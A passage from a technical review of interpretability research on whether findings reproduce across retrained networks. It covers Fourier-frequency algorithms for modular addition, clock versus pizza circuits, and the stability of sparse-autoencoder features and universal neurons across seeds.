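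The inputs can also favour some frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) encoded numbers with a pattern made of three waves of different strengths, and the network learned the strongest wave first. In the usual encoding, each number has its own input, so all frequencies are equally strong and the seed determines which one the network learns first.

A network needs few frequencies because the right answer's lead over the others grows quickly as the network adds frequencies. A theorem by McCracken and colleagues implies that, for modulus p = 113, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other. For a modulus ten times as large, six frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead of 0.6. But networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings (the vectors that represent each number) learn every frequency, so the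 finding that such a network uses frequency 42 survives retraining.

### When one relabelling is enough

Multiplying the inputs and outputs by u only reorders the rows of a network's embedding and output tables. Unlike permutation symmetry, this changes the function slightly. The right answers stay the same, but the scores of the wrong answers change.

Any single frequency k can become any other frequency l this way, with u = l/k modulo p. For a whole set, the same u has to work for every frequency at once:

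$$\{\pm uk_1,\dots,\pm uk_m\}=\{\pm l_1,\dots,\pm l_m\}\pmod p.$$

For p = 11, multiplying by 3 maps {1, 2} onto {3, 5}, because 6 and 5 count as the same frequency. But no multiplier maps {1, 2} onto {1, 3}, because any multiplier that keeps 1 in place also keeps 2 in place, and any that moves 1 to 3 moves 2 to 5.

This difference affects how confident the network is in the right answer. With frequencies 1 and 2, the right answer leads by 0.74, and with 1 and 3 it leads by 1.30. Relabelling the numbers can't change the lead, so the second network is more confident under any labelling.

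Among the five networks trained modulo 113, only seeds 1, 3 and 4 have frequency sets of the same size, and no multiplier maps any of those sets onto another. Two random sets of four would match this way only about once in 6,600 tries. So a claim about particular frequencies fails in retrained networks, as does the weaker claim that the networks are relabelled copies of one another, but the claim that they all add angles at a few frequencies holds.

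Theory also gives some support for leaving the frequencies out of the description. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough ReLU network can add correctly with any nonzero frequencies, as long as its hidden units' waves start at random points in their cycles (their phases). *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that wide trained networks spread these phases evenly within each group of units that shares a frequency.

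### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that place numbers on a circle may still add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant. They called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the clock, and found that the networks with constant attention used a different one, which they called the pizza.

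A clock network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying values from the two inputs, an operation attention can perform. A pizza network instead takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 9 and 9 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9. The direction of the line therefore gives the answer.

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double that angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units can compute each absolute value.

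The method has trouble when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. This shows up as an extra factor in the score:

$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad\text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

For p = 59, the extra factor ranges from 1 down to about 0.03. Different frequencies work poorly for different pairs, so a pizza network needs several frequencies. A pizza network answered 32.8% of the sums correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embeddings, and 91.4% when they kept three. A clock network with three circles answered all of them correctly.

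They used two measures to separate the algorithms:

- Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a score's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings. It should be 1 for a pizza, which adds the embeddings before doing anything else, and lower for a clock.
- Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on a − b. To compute it, one finds the standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, averages over all differences and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs.

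Their example networks scored very differently:

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Constant attention (pizza) | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Zhong and colleagues then blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But the architecture alone did not determine the algorithm, because after several tries with fully ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, they obtained a network that used the pizza algorithm.

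These results cover only networks whose embeddings form almost perfect circles. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on new sums, 34% met that standard, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and nobody worked out how these networks add.

That is hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' finding that every network that generalised with weight decay used some version of their algorithm. The training data may explain part of the difference. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the sums, compared with Nanda and colleagues' 30%. When Nanda and colleagues trained one network on 80%, their formula explained only 64% of the variance in its scores.

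### From numbers to permutations

Addition modulo p is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups:

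1. Represent each element g by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements.
2. Multiply the matrices of a and b to get the matrix of their combination, ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so this approach includes the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. Choosing a frequency is a special case of choosing an irreducible representation, which is one of a group's basic families of matrices.

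The main network, trained on reorderings of five objects, used two of these families. One assigns each reordering the number 1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%.

Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently used this algorithm, but that the seed affected which families they learned, how many and in what order. They call this weak universality: networks share principles but differ somewhat arbitrarily in the details. Under strong universality, networks would learn the same features and circuits every time. Networks trained on permutations differ more fundamentally than those trained on addition modulo a prime, because relabelling the elements cannot turn single numbers into 4 × 4 matrices.

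*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputes that these networks multiply matrices and instead describes them in terms of cosets, which are sets such as the 24 reorderings that move the first object to a given place. According to McCracken and colleagues, it studied networks trained under identical conditions, so the dispute is about how to interpret the networks rather than about differences between seeds. Both papers support their accounts with ablations, which suggests that passing an ablation test isn't enough to single out one description.

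### One algorithm after all?

McCracken and colleagues try to unify all these accounts under one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors, but a hidden unit with frequency k still responds only to answers close together on its circle. Combining several frequencies leaves one answer that fits them all.

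They tested this by fitting each first-layer unit with the sum of a simple wave in a and a simple wave in b. Replacing the units with these fits preserved accuracy across many architectures and training settings. Related structure appears in different kinds of networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the trigonometric algorithm in a recurrent network, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the algorithm's product terms in an image generator that receives pictures of the two numbers.

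The unification works partly because the description is so general. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits may be very different implementations. They haven't tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that clock and pizza networks are nearly the same. They prove that if each first-layer unit is the sum of a simple wave in a and a simple wave in b, the inputs to those units can take only two shapes, neither of which is the clock's circle. The shape is a disc, as in the pizza, if every unit's two waves have the same phase, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if the phases are independent.

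They then examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation within a group of units that shared a frequency, and both networks formed the pizza's disc. They also compared where units respond most strongly across hundreds of newly trained networks. The distributions for networks with ordinary and constant attention were at most 0.034 apart on a standard distance measure, while those for networks that concatenate the two embeddings were at least 0.17 from either.

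This is good evidence against a clean split in the first layer. But Zhong and colleagues defined the pizza algorithm mainly by its scores, and those still differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the two older measures, the scores for the two kinds of attention overlapped but were 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance and 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity. They nonetheless describe the two kinds as very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.78 gap. They also report that some units in networks with ordinary attention contain a term that depends on the sum, as one would expect if attention does a little of the multiplying.

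The two kinds of network most plausibly represent the inputs in much the same subspace, but differ in degree in how they compute an answer from them. If so, "clock" and "pizza" better describe the ends of a range than two separate algorithms.

### Comparing networks without describing them first

Sun and Toneva compare two networks without writing down their algorithms. They test whether one network's activations are closer to those of its own variant, altered only outside the circuit, or to those of the other network. The test is based on the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

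They make this comparison once for each network in each of n rounds. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If a network is closer to its own variant in s of the 2n comparisons, the score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

With ten rounds, a network that is closer to its own variant in 17 of the 20 comparisons scores 0.3, and a network whose comparisons split evenly scores 1.

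Sun and Toneva's test separated sorting from counting almost perfectly in their toy task. They also applied it to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using ten variants per model and 200 sentences. Earlier circuit studies had concluded that models within each family solve this task similarly, but that the two families solve it differently. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

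However, models in one family also share their training data, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. It is also unclear what intermediate scores mean. Within GPT-2, ordinary next-word prediction scored 0.48 against a task of naming parts of speech, although these are hardly the same process. The test also still requires researchers to find each network's circuit, so they know which components they can safely alter.

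In modular addition, two networks with no frequency in common would probably score close to 0 on this test, even though both add angles in the same way. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of sums, so no linear map can turn one into another. Relabelling the inputs first, by multiplying them all by the same number, would fix this for networks with one frequency each, but a single multiplier will rarely align all the frequencies of networks with several.

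## Sparse-autoencoder features across dictionaries and networks

In modular addition, researchers can work out what features to expect from the mathematics of the task, but in a language model they have to search for them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Training an SAE involves its own random seed, so two dictionaries trained on the same network may contain different features. Two retrained networks may also differ in their features. If researchers train one SAE on each of two networks and the features don't match, either the networks or the dictionaries could be the reason.

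### Training an SAE and matching its features

Given an activation vector x, a common type of SAE computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(Ex+e),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz+d.$$

The encoder E gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets e and d to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². An older type of sparse autoencoder keeps all positive scores and adds an L1 penalty, proportional to their sum, to the loss.

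Features have no natural order, so researchers must match them before comparing two dictionaries. The strict method computes the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, then finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. A quicker method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several features share the same one.

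Cosine similarity between features is meaningful only if both dictionaries use the same coordinates, and retrained networks don't share coordinates. For retrained networks, one can instead run the same text through both and correlate the features' activations across tokens. This doesn't require aligning the coordinates, but two features that are active on the same tokens may still affect the output differently.

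### Two dictionaries for one network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same feature in another SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure was 30%.

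Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could tell which texts activated the feature with about 87% accuracy. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A convincing description of a feature is therefore little evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

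The overlap between SAEs' features depends heavily on how researchers train them. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a 15-feature SAE five times and matched 93.3% of the features on average. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features in two SAEs were each other's nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

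An SAE can also seem fully trained before its dictionary has settled. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained SAEs on a transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Their reconstruction error stopped falling by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries.

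### The same plane, different directions

Two dictionaries can both be correct and have no features in common. Suppose that some of a network's activations lie in a plane, and that two SAEs each have three features there:

| Dictionary | Directions of its features |
|---|---|
| A | 0°, 120° and 240° |
| B | 60°, 180° and 300° |

Let each SAE use up to two features at a time, with positive scores. Every point in the plane lies along one direction or between two neighbouring ones, so both dictionaries can reconstruct every point exactly. For the point (2, 0), dictionary A gives its 0° feature a score of 2. Dictionary B gives its 60° and 300° features a score of 2 each:

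$$2\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)+2\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)=(2,0).$$

The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5), so no feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold. Both dictionaries support the claim that the network uses this plane, but only one supports the claim that the network has a feature at 0°.

If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary is better. Even if they lie only along A's three directions, both dictionaries have zero error with k = 2, so training does not favour A. In the same case with k = 1, A still has zero error, while B loses 75% of each activation's squared length. An L1 penalty also favours A, whose scores for (2, 0) add up to 2, compared with 4 for B. This may partly explain why TopK dictionaries vary more as k increases, and why several studies have found L1 dictionaries more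 reproducible.

### Features that vary within a stable span

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether real SAEs behave like the two dictionaries in the plane. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

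About half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model, layer and dictionary size were different, and only the decoder directions had to match. Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching gave nearly the same matched features.

They then compared types of SAE on the same layer. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

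| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

TopK SAEs that reconstructed activations better had less stable features. But JumpReLU reconstructed activations as well as the largest TopK setting, with a third as many unstable features, so the trade-off is not fixed. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

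The unstable features had less effect on the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

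The researchers tested whether the unstable features shared a span by finding the subspace that best captured them in one SAE and measuring how well it captured those in another. It did almost as well as the second SAE's own best subspace. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions, and it worked nearly as well on a different seed. These features seem to occupy the same region of activation space in each SAE, whatever they represent.

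That region is far larger than a plane, however, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of random directions, so some overlap is inevitable. The claim that the span is stable is therefore well supported here but not very specific.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 independent features and 20 that shared a plane. SAEs recovered the independent features almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, because 20 randomly placed directions in a plane would nearly always include one close enough to count as a match. The SAEs probably learned fewer than 20 features there, or features that pointed partly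 out of the plane. The researchers acknowledge that their model does not account for every unstable feature in a real network.

Stability is worth measuring because automated descriptions of SAE features can score highly even when few of the features are stable. This happened in a control using SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, which had few stable features over a wide range of thresholds.

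Coarser findings can be more reproducible even when single features vary. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trained three SAEs on the vectors that a Qwen model uses to score each vocabulary token, to find groups of related tokens. A third SAE recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens that the other two agreed on, compared with 43% to 49% for a simple nearest-neighbour method. The full groups still varied from run to run.

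### Agreement inherited from the starting weights

High agreement between dictionaries can also be misleading. Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed archetypal SAEs, in which each direction is a weighted average of cluster centres from the data, plus a limited correction in some versions. They reported that this made dictionaries more reproducible. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that all the runs started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

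They distinguish stability (two runs agree at the end) from stabilisation (runs with different starting points converge). They compared three kinds of SAE to separate the effect of the shared start from that of the constraint. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched directions in two runs (lower means more similar) and the variance explained in Pythia-160M.

| SAE | Distance, image model | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
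|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Dictionaries were most similar when SAEs shared a starting point without the archetypal constraint, and adding the constraint made them less similar. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different starting points, the distance between their dictionaries fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. The original evidence does not show that the constraint helps, though it might in other settings, since these tests used only one layer of a language model and pictures of rabbits.

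A second problem arises when the average activation is far from the origin, because vectors from the origin to different parts of the data then point in similar directions. In Pythia-160M, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to almost zero.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that it used the same seed to set the starting weights of every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. They suspect that this explains some earlier reports of matching features in neighbouring layers.

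Such choices may also explain some conflicting results. Brzozowski and Chung note that Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Both studies varied the starting weights and fixed the order of the data, so some other difference must explain the conflict, perhaps the number of features that never activate.

### Noise in SAE benchmarks

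Researchers sometimes compare SAEs by their benchmark scores rather than by matching their features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test in a standard suite five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the evaluation seed, so any difference between those scores is measurement noise.

Noise varied widely between tests. For automated descriptions, the average score was 0.839, and two single scores had to differ by 0.016 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Another test checks whether removing the features for one concept leaves related concepts intact. In one version of this test, the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

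Retraining the SAE adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. A difference in scores between two networks, with one SAE trained on each, would therefore be weak evidence that the networks themselves differ.

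### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 seeds

Individual neurons avoid the problem of unstable dictionaries because they are part of the network itself. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five retrained networks with GPT-2 Small's architecture and five with the larger GPT-2 Medium's. They ran 100 million tokens through each network and correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other networks.

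To measure how good the best match would be by chance, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them. For neuron i, they averaged the difference between the two best correlations over the set M of other networks:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big).$$

Here ρ is the correlation with a real neuron and ρ̄ is the correlation with a random mixture. A neuron whose best correlations average 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with mixtures scores 0.6.

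The researchers called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary. In one GPT-2 Medium network, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met the cutoff. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

Most universal neurons had a clear role. Some responded to a particular word, to a position in the text or to a comma just before the current token. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to that letter. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them significantly increased the loss.

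A broader pattern recurred more reliably than individual neurons did. In all five GPT-2 Medium networks, neurons that promote a set of related words became more common in the second half of the model, but neurons that suppress such sets were predominant near the very end.

Retrained networks may share many features despite the low percentages, because a network can spread one feature over many neurons, and two networks may spread it differently. SAEs should be able to recover such features, but using them brings back the problem of unstable dictionaries.

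### What a mismatch between networks has to exceed

Let q be the share of features that match between two SAEs on the same network. Suppose that a share s of the network's features also exist in a retrained one, and that these are as easy for an SAE to find as the rest. Two SAEs on different networks would then have a match rate of about

$$q_{\text{between}}\approx s\,q.$$

With q = 0.42, two networks with exactly the same features would have a match rate of only 42%. A match rate of 40% would therefore suggest that two networks share about 95% of their features, and a rate of 21% would suggest that they share half.

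This correction is rough. Frequently active features are easier for SAEs to find again and are probably more likely to exist in both networks, so the ratio may overstate s. Errors in aligning the networks would lower the ratio. When q is as low as the 1% to 4% in the pruning study, a difference is very hard to detect.

Estimating both rates requires several SAEs for each of several retrained networks. *PhysSAE* (2026) used this design, with three SAEs per network, on small networks that solve physics equations. Matched directions had an average cosine of only about 0.35 even within one network, so a similar figure between networks could not have been attributed to retraining. But a measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable across retrained networks, so in this case a finding about the features as a group survived better than the individual features did.

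### One dictionary for several networks

Another approach is to apply a single SAE to every network. This often works for fine-tuned models, which largely keep their base model's coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tried it on nine retrained Pythia-70M networks (details are in an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*). When the SAE from one network reconstructed the activations of the others, the average variance explained ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. A negative value means the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation. After a single rotation, fitted to a batch of activations, the average variance explained rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

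The improvement is striking, but it doesn't establish the post's conclusion that the networks have the same features up to a rotation. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding meaningful features. The rotation may have done little more than line up the directions in which the activations vary most.

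The post also reports that SAEs trained separately on the Pythia networks had decoder directions with an average best-match cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, before any rotation. This is puzzling because the same feature should point in unrelated directions if the networks' coordinates differ by a random rotation. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, and the best of 16,000 would be below 0.2. The high similarity could arise if the SAEs started from the same weights and many decoder directions barely moved during training. The post doesn't report whether the SAEs started from the same weights, so the high cosines are not good evidence that the networks learned the same features.

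*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to translate the activations of four language models into a common space and trains a single SAE there. On the same text, any two of the models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features. The overlap was similar for a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. Some of this agreement comes from the adapters themselves, because their purpose is to make the models' activations compatible.

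A crosscoder learns one set of features for two networks, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. A feature counts as exclusive to one network if only that network's decoder makes much use of it. This count can be wrong, because the crosscoder may use two exclusive features, one for each network, to represent something the networks have in common. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore forces 6% of the features to be shared, so the number of exclusive features depends partly on the crosscoder's design.

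The newest crosscoder comparisons also involve networks that differ in much more than their seed. For example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. An experiment to isolate the effect of the seed would train crosscoders on two networks that differ only in seed, and repeat the crosscoder training from several initialisations. Running the same procedure on two copies of one network would provide a baseline, because any feature it found in only one copy would be an artefact.
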